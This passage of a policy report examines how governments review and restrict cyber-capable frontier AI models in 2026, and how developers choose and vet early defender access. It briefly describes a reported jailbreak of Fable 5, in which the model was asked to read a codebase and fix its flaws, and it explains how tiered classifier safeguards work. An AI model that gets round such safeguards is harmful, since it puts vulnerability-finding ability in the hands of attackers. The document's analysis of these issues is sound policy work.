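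CAISI looks for risks involving hacking, biology and chemical weapons, according to Desmarais (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* notes that CAISI can test a model before and after release, and that developers may give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Access to these versions matters a great deal for hacking, because a test of GPT-5.5 with its filters on mostly measures the filters. A full review also needs the filtered version, because that is the one the public will get.

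AISI, its British counterpart, also depends on developers for access before release. It publishes many of its results, including those on Mythos Preview and Astra, which makes them more useful to outsiders than a private briefing would be. AISI is not a regulator, and neither institute can stop a release because a model did badly. A bad result still puts some pressure on a company, because ignoring an official warning would be hard to defend after an attack.

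A government may still block a model whose safeguards did well in testing. Anthropic had the US government, AISI and several private organisations attack the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 before its launch on 9 June. Three days after the launch, the US government effectively took the model off the market.

### The objection to wider access for Mythos Preview

The first reported intervention concerned a model that Anthropic had already restricted. On 29 April, an administration official confirmed that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos Preview to more organisations, as Lowenkron and Anderson reported in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) gave the number of companies as 120, while The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70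 companies* gave it as 70. Both figures could be right if the plan was to add 70 companies to the about 50 that already had the model.

The White House's reasons were security and computing power. Each new organisation adds to the security risk because access could leak from it. If each had an independent 1% chance of a leak, going from 50 organisations to 120 would raise the chance of at least one leak from 39% to 70%. The concern about computing power is harder to assess because the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive government systems, was itself using the model. This gave the government its own reason to want fewer customers competing for capacity.

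The objection was not an order, and Anthropic later announced an expansion of Project Glasswing, although it was still looking to admit more businesses in mid-June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. It is unclear whether the White House had dropped its objection or Anthropic went ahead despite it.

### The order that switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5

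On 12 June, the Commerce Department issued a legally binding order requiring Anthropic to get an export licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, because US export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone.

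The department relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, according to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known use of export controls of this kind. Export controls are poorly suited to this problem. As written, they would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while cutting off a British hospital's security team. In practice, everyone lost access, including the American companies that were using Mythos 5 to repair their software.

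Nearly everything known about the government's reason comes from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic said the letter gave no details, and that it understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a way of getting around the model's safeguards. The technique was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and Anthropic said other public models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same.

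If that account is complete, the order was a poor decision, since switching off Fable 5 would not have taken the ability away from anyone. But Anthropic was defending its product, and officials may have had information they did not share. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that no such review was required. A review might have brought in someone who could explain whether the demonstrated ability was ordinary.

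The Commerce Department allowed a limited return of Mythos 5 on 26 June and withdrew the export controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, after 18 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick referred to an evaluation of the current "diversion risks", the risks of the models reaching the wrong people, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

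### The request to limit GPT-5.6

On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, one responsible for cyber security and the other for science and technology, had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Its source said the reasons were the model's "Mythos-like" capability and a wish to be sure that the safeguards were adequate.

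OpenAI agreed. The next day, it announced that customers would first need government clearance, as Fortune (2026) reported. CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, two weeks after news of the request.

When Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) described the outcome as a green light, a White House official objected: "No such permission is required or granted." That may be legally correct, but OpenAI could hardly treat the request as ordinary advice when another department had just forced a competitor to shut down two models. OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before that order, however, so fear was probably not its only motive for cooperating.

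OpenAI complied with the arrangement but objected to it. According to Hiru News, the company argued that government control of access should not become the norm because it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and others who need them. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, made a broader objection in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), warning that such restrictions departed from the pro-innovation strategy Trump had chosen for the race with other countries.

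### The suspicion of favouritism

Three days before the news about GPT-5.6, OpenAI released an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber with abilities that rivalled those of Mythos, and the government did not intervene. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) asked what had triggered the action against Anthropic. The reason may be that only vetted defenders could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, while Fable 5 was open to the public. That could explain why the order covered Fable 5, but not why it also covered Mythos 5, which was restricted too.

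Anthropic was also in a political dispute with the administration, which was trying to blacklist it as a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its software without conditions. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that officials were negotiating to use Mythos Preview themselves at the same time. These facts make favouritism plausible. The later request to OpenAI is evidence against it, since the government restricted Anthropic's main competitor for a similar reason within two weeks. But the government gave OpenAI time to prepare and only made a request, whereas it had sent Anthropic a binding letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon.

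Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether the difference came from the models, the safeguards or the politics, so even a fair decision would look suspicious.

### The unpublished framework

The administration had already begun to design a more regular process. Trump declined to sign an early version of the order on 21 May because he feared it would make the United States lose its lead over China, according to PBS. He signed the final version, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June.

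The order sets up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. After consulting other officials, the NSA director decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask whether a model they are building would count. If it does, they can voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that get it next. The order rules out using this process as a basis for mandatory licensing. The Commerce Department could still issue the export order ten days later because it used a different law. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) described the June order as voluntary in form but noted the extensive official process it created.

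Under the order, the 30-day review comes before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, although news reports often describe it as a review before public release. It can therefore also delay the first defenders. If attackers will have a comparable model in six months whatever the government does, the wait uses up about a sixth of the defenders' head start, or about a third if attackers will have one in three months. The wait is worthwhile if the government finds a serious weakness in the safeguards or uses the time to protect important systems. Otherwise, the developer could let a few maintainers start work during the review.

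The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was finished but did not publish it. Several of its terms became known through Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026):

- It covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition.
- It excludes open-weight models.
- During the review, the developer limits its own employees' access, keeps the model in a high-security environment and logs who uses it.
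- Officials from several parts of the government take part in the review.

At the meeting where companies saw the framework, officials encouraged them to submit versions as close as possible to the ones they would release. Testing a near-final version avoids the problem AISI had with its older checkpoint of Mythos Preview, but it also means the government sees the model late, when the developer has a launch date and little time to fix anything serious.

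The largest gap in the voluntary American review is that it excludes open-weight models. The case for checking these models before release is stronger because nobody can withdraw them after a mistake. Chinese companies would probably ignore the review, but that is no reason to exempt American open models.

There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that detailed tests of attack skills could help malicious users evaluate and improve their own systems. A secret test is also less likely to end up in a model's training data.

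Keeping the procedure secret is much harder to justify. The order does not classify the framework, and an official told Axios only that the administration was not obliged to broadcast it just because it was unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on a draft. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller developers complained about not being kept informed, and the public did not know who the trusted partners would be. The government could publish deadlines, grounds for objecting and a way to appeal without revealing any test questions.

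### The agency that also uses flaws

The NSA's role creates a conflict of interest. Its experts know a lot about how foreign governments break into computers, which makes them unusually good judges of a model's hacking ability. But the agency also breaks into computers, and a zero-day is useful for that only until someone fixes it.

This conflict has caused harm before. The NSA knew of a serious flaw in Windows and kept an exploit, later called EternalBlue, to use in its own operations. After the exploit leaked, Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017, and a group called the Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April. In May, the WannaCry ransomware used it to spread to about 150 countries, and British hospitals were among its many victims. The US government has a formal process for deciding which flaws to disclose and which to keep, but most of its decisions are secret.

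A model that finds hundreds of flaws a month increases both the potential benefits and the risks. The June order created a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury with the NSA and the civilian cyber agency CISA, to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of fixes. If ten companies scan the same library, the clearinghouse can send its maintainer one report instead of ten and warn the power companies that depend on the library. However, the clearinghouse would also hold a list of serious unfixed flaws, and the order sets no deadline for telling the maintainers.

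Developers can reduce the risk by reporting each flaw to the software's maintainer and the government at the same time, and by keeping the usual disclosure deadlines. An agency could still exploit the flaw before it is fixed, but it could not keep the maintainer from learning about it.

### Voluntary promises and stalled laws

On 29 September, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including the risk that a model hacks other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor should check it independently. An independent board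 committee should receive the reports and make sure that problems are fixed.

The board committee is the part of the accord that affects a release most directly. If its members learn from an auditor that the safeguards don't work, they will find it harder to approve the launch or to claim afterwards that they weren't told. But the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

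Voluntary promises are weakest at binding competitors, which is where governments could help most. If the law makes two rivals wait, neither gains an advantage over the other, although a developer in another country still might. In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let Washington block unsafe models and override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. A Republican objection then blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, as Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*.

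Even in its protest against the June order, Anthropic supported a government power to block unsafe releases, provided that the process was set out in law, transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The statement made the company look reasonable during a dispute, but it deserves some weight because a government could later use that power against Anthropic. A law of this kind would still need people who can judge a hacking model within days, or delays like those improvised in June would become a permanent part of the process.

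### What the European Commission can do

The European Union already has such a law, the AI Act, adopted in 2024. Developers don't need the European Commission's approval before launching a general-purpose model, but once a model is on the market, the Commission can demand information and evaluate the model, if necessary by accessing its source code. Under Article 93, it can then require the developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine companies that don't comply up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

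These powers may still apply to a restricted release. The Act covers any supply of a model for use on the EU market in the course of business, whether paid or free. A developer that gives a hacking model to one bank in Frankfurt has therefore probably put it on the market, even if the public can't use it. If only American companies get the model, it is probably outside the Commission's reach, and European defenders go without it. Applying the law strictly could encourage developers to exclude Europeans from the first release.

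The Act doesn't cover most internal models, because it excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. This exclusion doesn't apply to testing in real-world conditions, and the Act's introductory text suggests that a model used internally can count as being on the market if it is essential to a service for customers. A developer that uses an unreleased model only for research is probably exempt. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during internal testing, so the Commission's power over releases would not have prevented it.

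### Preparing for a government review

A developer can avoid some of the problems of June by agreeing on the terms of government review before the model is ready. It should submit the version it plans to release, with and without safeguards, and get a written end date for the review. It should also ask for objections in writing, with enough technical detail to reproduce the problem, because Anthropic could not fix a jailbreak that officials had described only verbally.

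The developer also needs to know who speaks for the government. In June, the Commerce Department issued the export order, two White House offices made the request about GPT-5.6, CAISI ran the tests, and the NSA was to decide which models would be covered in future. Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved GPT-5.6. Making one official responsible for collecting those opinions would make it harder for one agency to stop a model days after another had cleared it.

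## Choosing who gets the model first

A developer that has chosen a restricted release and dealt with any government review still has to decide who gets access and in what order. The order matters because defenders' head start is short. If attackers will have a comparable model in six months, an organisation that gets access in the fifth month has only a few weeks to find flaws in its software, fix them and get the fixes to its users.

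### Structured and differential access

Structured access and differential access, the two main ideas behind these programmes, are older than the models of 2026. Toby Shevlane described structured access in a 2022 paper of that name. The developer keeps the model on computers it controls and lets people use it within limits they can't remove. Under differential access, the developer also deliberately gives defenders more access than everyone else. Anthropic's public model, Fable 5, is an example of structured access. With Mythos 5, Anthropic lifts the filters for selected defenders, which makes the access differential as well.

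Shaun Ee and colleagues proposed differential access for hacking in *Asymmetry by Design*, a 2025 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They suggested that developers promote access to low-risk abilities, manage access to riskier ones, and deny the most dangerous ones by default. Even when access was denied by default, they wanted some defenders to have the model so they could prepare for attackers eventually getting something similar.

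Giving defenders the model first works only if they can use it to make repairs. In 2020, Shevlane and Allan Dafoe asked when publishing research helps defenders more than attackers. Their answer depended partly on what each side would have learned anyway, how well it could use the knowledge, and whether a fix existed and could spread easily. Ee and colleagues also wanted developers to consider how mature a defender's security work is.

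Suppose a team can fix ten flaws a month and its existing tools report 15. If a new model raises the number of reports to 50, the team still fixes ten, and its backlog grows by 40 a month instead of five. The team benefits only if the model helps it pick the ten worst flaws or writes patches it can check quickly. Many teams may be in this position. The Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP, three groups that train and advise security workers, concluded in a joint report that organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term, according to CyberScoop.

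### Four criteria

**Reach** is the number of people who depend on the candidate's software, including those who have never heard of it. A small library may be part of thousands of products. In June, Anthropic estimated that for most of its new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Many of these partners were companies or nonprofits whose code other organisations rely on, so one repair could protect all of those organisations.

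**Repair capacity** depends on whether the candidate can change the software and get the new version installed. Useful evidence includes the usual time from report to fix, the number of serious reports still waiting, and the share of users who install a new version within a month of its release. A candidate with a long backlog may need programmers more than early access to the model.

**Security** is the candidate's ability to keep thieves and dishonest employees from using its access. It is better treated as a minimum requirement than traded against reach, because a stolen account endangers everyone, not just the candidate's own users.

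**Added value** is what the candidate would find with the restricted model beyond what it could find with the best model already available to it, whether or not it currently uses that model. An organisation that has never scanned its code would find many flaws with a restricted model, but it might find most of them with a public one.

The other three criteria multiply:

benefit = people who depend on the software × extra serious flaws found × share repaired before the head start ends

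A famous company that never repairs anything should score zero, and under this method it does. Adding up points for each criterion would give it a respectable score.

### Four candidates compared

The figures in this comparison are invented. The last column is the chance that someone misuses or steals the candidate's access during the head start.

| Candidate | People who depend on it | Extra serious flaws | Share repaired in time | Benefit, in millions | Chance of a leak |
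|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser maker | 1 billion | 40 | 90% | 36,000 | 0.1% |
| Lone maintainer of a widely used library | 500 million | 10 | 20% | 1,000 | 2% |
| Foreign central bank | 80 million | 10 | 60% | 480 | 0.2% |
| Regional hospital | 300,000 | 5 | 30% | 0.45 | 3% |

The browser maker is an easy choice. It writes its own code, has a security team and can update most users within days. The new model may add less there than elsewhere, because the company has probably already used every good public model. But GPT-6 Cyber's discoveries in Firefox suggest that even a well-searched browser still contains undiscovered vulnerabilities.

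If the developer accepts a leak risk of at most 0.5%, the library's maintainer doesn't qualify, even though giving them access would do about twice as much good as giving it to the bank. The maintainer has more reach but weaker security, and weighting the two differently doesn't really solve the problem. It would be better to give the model to a security firm or foundation that works with the maintainer, checks the findings and writes the patches. The maintainer then wouldn't need an account, and if this arrangement raises the share of flaws repaired to 80%, the benefit rises to 4,000.

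The formula doesn't fully account for the central bank's case for early access. The bank's staff benefit when a browser maker repairs its browser, but if the bank runs a payment system written for one country, nobody else will repair that system. The harm to each person could also be greater, since a long failure would stop wages and bills from being paid. If the developer counts harm to each of the bank's 80 million people as ten times the harm to a library user, the bank's score becomes 4,800 and it overtakes the library, even with the security firm's help. The ranking can therefore depend on a judgement about severity, which can't be derived from the number of users.

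The hospital ranks last for early access, far behind the others, although a successful attack on it could delay urgent treatment. It buys most of its software, so it often can't repair the flaws it finds. The companies that make its patient records system and scanners should get the model first. The hospital needs help installing updates, fixing its own settings and protecting passwords, and public models can do much of that work.

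A developer that filled 50 places strictly by score would probably choose 50 large software companies. The tenth operating system or cloud company would add less than the first, because these companies share much of the same code. It therefore makes sense to reserve some places for power, water, health and finance, even if each candidate scores lower on its own.

### The two designs of April 2026

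Anthropic chose the model's first users itself. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners. Nine are technology or security companies: Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Cisco, Broadcom, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. The other two are the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

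OpenAI had opened Trusted Access for Cyber in February and expanded it a week after Anthropic's announcement. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (OpenAI, 2026) rejected the idea that anyone should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". The company wanted clear criteria and identity checks that it could increasingly automate.

| | Project Glasswing | Trusted Access for Cyber |
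|---|---|---|
| Way in | Selection by Anthropic | Application and verification |
| Announced size | 11 named partners and over 40 other organisations | Thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams |
| Model | Mythos Preview | Existing models with fewer refusals; GPT-5.4-Cyber for the highest tiers |
| Credits | Up to $100 million | $10 million |
| Cash for open-source security | $4 million | None announced with the expansion |

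The release plans differed less than their slogans suggested. Most of the thousands of people OpenAI planned to give access to would get models that were already public, with fewer refusals. GPT-5.4-Cyber, the closer equivalent of Mythos Preview, went first to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

The first companies named were also similar. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists 17 companies, five of which were also Glasswing launch partners: Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Eight of the 17 were banks or other financial companies, including Bank of America, Citi and Goldman Sachs.

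Selecting partners by hand has advantages when a model is new. The developer can check each partner's security, ask for feedback and notice quickly if something goes wrong. It can also start with the most important software, whereas an open application process favours people who happen to hear about it and have time to apply.

But enrolling organisations manually doesn't scale. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need such abilities, and Cybersecurity Dive pointed out that the company could never enrol them all this way. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in the first eight weeks. At that pace, reaching 200,000 would take about two centuries.

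### Membership and access now

After the June expansion, Project Glasswing had about 200 members in more than 15 countries. In October, Anthropic moved them into the top tier of its expanded Cyber Verification Program, to which anyone with a paid account can apply. OpenAI's programme, now called Daybreak, had thousands of users in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces by 3 September, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). These totals aren't comparable, because OpenAI's covers all levels of access and Glasswing's covers only organisations with Anthropic's strongest model.

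Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and confirming that a flaw is real. Red Team Access adds writing exploits and authorised break-in tests, for up to 75 users per organisation. Specialized Access, for up to 25 users, is meant for high-risk tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Running critical infrastructure isn't enough to qualify for Specialized Access, and Anthropic expects Defense Access to suit most infrastructure operators.

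OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, intended use, risk and ability to strengthen security for others. Organisations can apply for Daybreak Blue or Red, but need a separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber. Individuals can apply only for Blue. The four candidates would therefore have roughly these options:

| Candidate | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Browser maker | Red Team Access, or Specialized Access if it was in Project Glasswing | Daybreak Red, and GPT-6 Cyber if separately approved |
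| Lone maintainer | Defense Access, including Mythos 5.2 | Daybreak Blue, with fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol but not from GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Regional hospital | Defense Access, or a security product that uses Mythos | Daybreak Blue, or a partner's product |
| Foreign central bank | Specialized Access, if it needs to test interbank transfers | Daybreak Blue, through the application route for governments |

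Anthropic and OpenAI have partly swapped positions since April. Anthropic, which began with selected partners, now lets individual maintainers apply to use its strongest model for defensive work. OpenAI, which argued against choosing defenders centrally, reduces refusals on its strongest general model only for organisations with Red approval. OpenAI may have a good reason, since an individual is usually easier to impersonate or rob than a company with a security team. But the maintainer of a library used by 500 million people still gets less access from OpenAI than a small firm that tests websites could get.

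### The commercial advantage of early access

Early access is valuable to a company that sells security. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. In March, after Fortune revealed that the model existed, shares in CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler, SentinelOne, Okta, Netskope and Tenable fell by between 5% and 11%, as Nolan reported. Investors feared that AI would reduce demand for these companies' products. Anthropic then named CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks as launch partners, but not the other five.

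OpenAI replies that security vendors can pass the protection on to their customers. A company that filters web traffic can block a new attack for all its customers while they wait for a patch. This is a good reason to include some vendors early, but it doesn't justify leaving out a rival vendor that could have done the same for its own customers.

The objection is much weaker when a partner repairs software that everyone uses. If Google fixes Chrome, its competitors' employees get the fix too. Developers could give a small group early access for repairs but let all qualified vendors start building products on the same day. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic did this. OpenAI introduced a partner programme for vendors in June and counted more than 35 products and services in September. Anthropic announced in August that partners were building Mythos 5 into their products, and firms can now apply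 for approval to serve customers. These steps shorten the first partners' head start but do not eliminate it.

The products also help organisations that could never pass the checks for direct access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest arrangement is to let a user steer the model directly. A hospital's security product can run the model in the background and show only an alert or a suggested patch. This seems the best option for most hospitals. It is not completely safe, because a list of flaws is useful to an attacker even without an exploit. For open-source software, the product would also have to check that the person requesting a scan isn't uploading a copy of someone else's code.

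The developers also gain. Help Net Security noted in *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders working without enterprise budgets* that the $1 billion is credit for OpenAI's own products, which the company wants recipients to use within six months. The program also covers training and technical support, and a small water company would rather have free help than none. Cash would let it choose a rival's model or hire someone, but if it builds its security routine around free credits, it will probably become a paying customer when they run out.

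In October, OpenAI told Daybreak members that it would use data from Blue sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out. Some users worried that OpenAI would use their work to train models that would compete with them, according to *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026). OpenAI then clarified that users could still opt out of training and that it would use the data only for safety.

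### Open-source maintainers and the flood of findings

Open-source maintainers can end up handling vulnerability reports without having access to the model. O'Shei (2026) argues in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that vetted access protects companies that can afford the compliance work, while leaving the independent projects they depend on "on the receiving end of automated discovery tools".

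In an early update on Project Glasswing, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Anthropic and six outside security firms had checked 1,752 of these serious ones and found that 90.6% were real, but that only 62.4% deserved the high or critical rating. The share of real vulnerabilities is good for automatic reports, but a maintainer who trusted every rating would treat many ordinary bugs as emergencies.

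If 90.6% of the 6,202 more serious reports are real, maintainers have about 5,600 flaws to repair. At one day per repair and 220 working days a year, that is about 25 years of work for one person. At $150,000 a year, the work would cost about $3.8 million, close to the $4 million that Anthropic donated. The salary and the time per repair are guesses, and the estimate excludes nearly 17,000 less serious reports. Money may be less of a constraint than finding people who know each project well enough to change it safely.

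Both companies had included open source from the start. Of Anthropic's $4 million, $2.5 million went through the Linux Foundation to two security programmes, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation. Maintainers could also apply for access through a separate programme. The Eclipse Foundation, an open-source organisation based in Europe, was in Project Glasswing from the beginning and had a small team of experts scan a large body of code, according to FS-ISAC's *EWS* (2026).

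OpenAI's free scanning had reached more than 1,000 open-source projects by April. The first recipients of its $10 million in credits were the security firms Socket, Semgrep, Calif and Trail of Bits. OpenAI later helped fund Patch the Planet, which helps maintainers deal with flaws found by AI. In August, Anthropic added $35 million in credits for organisations that patch open-source software.

These measures address the complaint about access fairly well, but the one about workload only partly. As OpenAI pointed out, vulnerability reports protect nobody until someone confirms the problem and gets a fix installed. A volunteer with two free evenings a week may not want another tool. A confirmed report with a tested patch and a person to answer questions would help more. A developer could require any partner that scans other people's code to provide these, and ask it to send reports no faster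 than the maintainer can handle them, unless a flaw is urgent.

### Countries outside the first group

All 11 of Anthropic's named launch partners and all 17 companies on OpenAI's April list have their headquarters in the United States. The usual defence of this is that their software is used worldwide, and a repair to Windows or the iPhone does protect people in other countries too. But it doesn't fix flaws in a tax system or payment network that one country built for itself.

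Access has since spread, mostly to allies. The organisations that Anthropic added in June came from more than 15 countries and included operators of power, water and health services. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had also received access. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported that, by late June, OpenAI had partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea and EU institutions. OpenAI had given GPT-5.4-Cyber to the American and British testing institutes in April.

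A testing institute can use its access to judge how dangerous the model is, and an agency such as ENISA can use it to warn and advise others. Neither can repair a bank's software, so the bank or its suppliers need access too. A list of partner governments is therefore a poor guide to how many foreign systems are safer.

American defenders also tend to get the better terms first. OpenAI started its billion-dollar programme in the United States and promised to extend it to partner countries within weeks. A week later, in an announcement about the US government, OpenAI promised Blue access at half price to every verified government entity. Starting at home is practical because a company knows the local institutions and can check them more easily. But attackers may turn to countries whose defenders are still waiting.

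A foreign central bank that wants Anthropic's top tier to test its payment system has to explain what it can't do with the lower tiers, and Anthropic reviews every such application together with the US government. An ally may accept this, but a country with worse relations with the US may not want American officials to know which parts of its financial system it is worried about, especially since the NSA also breaks into foreign computers. The June export order gave such countries another reason for caution, because it showed that the US government could cut off foreign users within hours.

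A developer could reduce the problem by letting a trusted local organisation run the model for several institutions, or by offering products that return only findings and patches. Neither would protect a country from losing access if relations worsened. To avoid that risk, the country would need its own model or an open-weight one, which may be months behind.

### The developer as gatekeeper

Axios called the two companies kingmakers and pointed out that selective access lets them restrict dangerous abilities while also selling them. This gives the companies an incentive to prefer large customers, which are also usually able to protect their accounts and repair their software. An outsider who sees a famous bank on the list therefore can't tell whether the developer chose it for its importance or its budget.

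OpenAI responded by replacing personal choices with objective checks. Identity is easy to check objectively, but an applicant's ability to strengthen security for others, now one of OpenAI's selection factors, is much more subjective. OpenAI says that buying its products or signing a contract can't guarantee access, which is a useful rule but hard for outsiders to verify.

Anthropic's current programme has clearer criteria. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access can show, for example, a recognised accreditation or recent credit for finding a vulnerability. Smaller firms without these can submit other evidence, including proof that at least two testers hold professional certificates. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. But Anthropic still decides who gets access and can withdraw it at its sole discretion.

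In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body with members from companies and governments might eventually be best placed to do this kind of work. Such a body could choose the first users regardless of who buys more tokens, though it would need quick procedures and people who understand both software and security. Until one exists, developers could let an outside panel hear appeals, and could publish how many applicants they reject and why, broken down by country and size of organisation. Outsiders could then see whether small maintainers of widely used code were repeatedly rejected while large customers with little reach got in.

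## Setting the conditions of access

A developer can give a reliable company access to its model and still lose control of it, because an employee may misuse the model or a thief may take over an account. Conditions of access limit what each approved user can do and help the developer notice when something goes wrong. They also slow defenders down and keep some honest people out.

### What each tier unlocks

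In early December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic offered these levels of access:

| Access | Who can get it | What it unlocks for security work |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's default | Anyone | General models, including Astra, with standard safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals from GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not from Astra |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals from Astra too; GPT-5.6-Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |
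| Anthropic's public models, including Fable 5.2 | Anyone | Code review, patching known flaws, sorting security alerts |
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Mythos 5.2 for analysing malware, responding to break-ins and confirming flaws |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Mythos 5.2 for writing exploits and authorised break-in tests |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Mythos 5.2 for attacking critical infrastructure in authorised tests |

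Approval for Daybreak takes effect only when an administrator turns on access for particular people or projects. People who sign in to Codex through ChatGPT must also switch it on before making a request. This is a sensible default, since most of a company's programmers never need a model that refuses less.

OpenAI and Anthropic build their restricted versions differently. OpenAI trains separate Cyber models. It trained the first GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, while GPT-5.6-Cyber also did better than its parent model at some security tasks. Anthropic's system card for version 5.1 describes Fable and Mythos as "two configurations" of a single model, and they differ only in their safeguards. Fable's filters are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch to a weaker model,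 and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5.

Mythos has filters too. Since October, Anthropic has adjusted them to the user's tier, so a maintainer with Defense Access can confirm a flaw with Mythos 5.2 but may be blocked when developing an attack tool. The programme leaves the biology filters in place at every tier.

Releasing one model to everyone gives the public nearly all of its abilities, but only the safeguards keep ordinary customers from using the dangerous ones. GPT-6 Cyber is a separate model, so someone who gets past the safeguards on GPT-6 Sol still doesn't have access to it. OpenAI has less of this protection with Astra, which it sells to the public despite rating it Critical.

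### Proving identity and defensive work

An individual who applies to Anthropic needs an original government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. OpenAI requires individuals to be at least 18, pay for a plan, verify their identity and register a physical security key, a small device for signing in. The key keeps out a thief who has only the password, which matters because an account where the model refuses fewer requests is worth stealing. A user who loses every key and recovery code may lose the account for good.

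OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* sets out the extra steps for organisations. An outside firm, Persona, verifies the business, then OpenAI does its own checks and specifies which users, models and projects are approved. Daybreak Red customers must use single sign-on, which gives each employee one company login that the employer can cancel. By default, GPT-6 Cyber also rejects requests from other software unless they come from approved network addresses.

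Anthropic asks for more security at each tier:

- **Defense Access** requires a second proof of identity at sign-in, and the keys that programs use to reach the model must change at least every seven days. From 15 December, the sign-in must also resist phishing (tricking people into giving away their login), and long-lived keys will no longer work.
- **Red Team Access** adds company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network connections and background checks.
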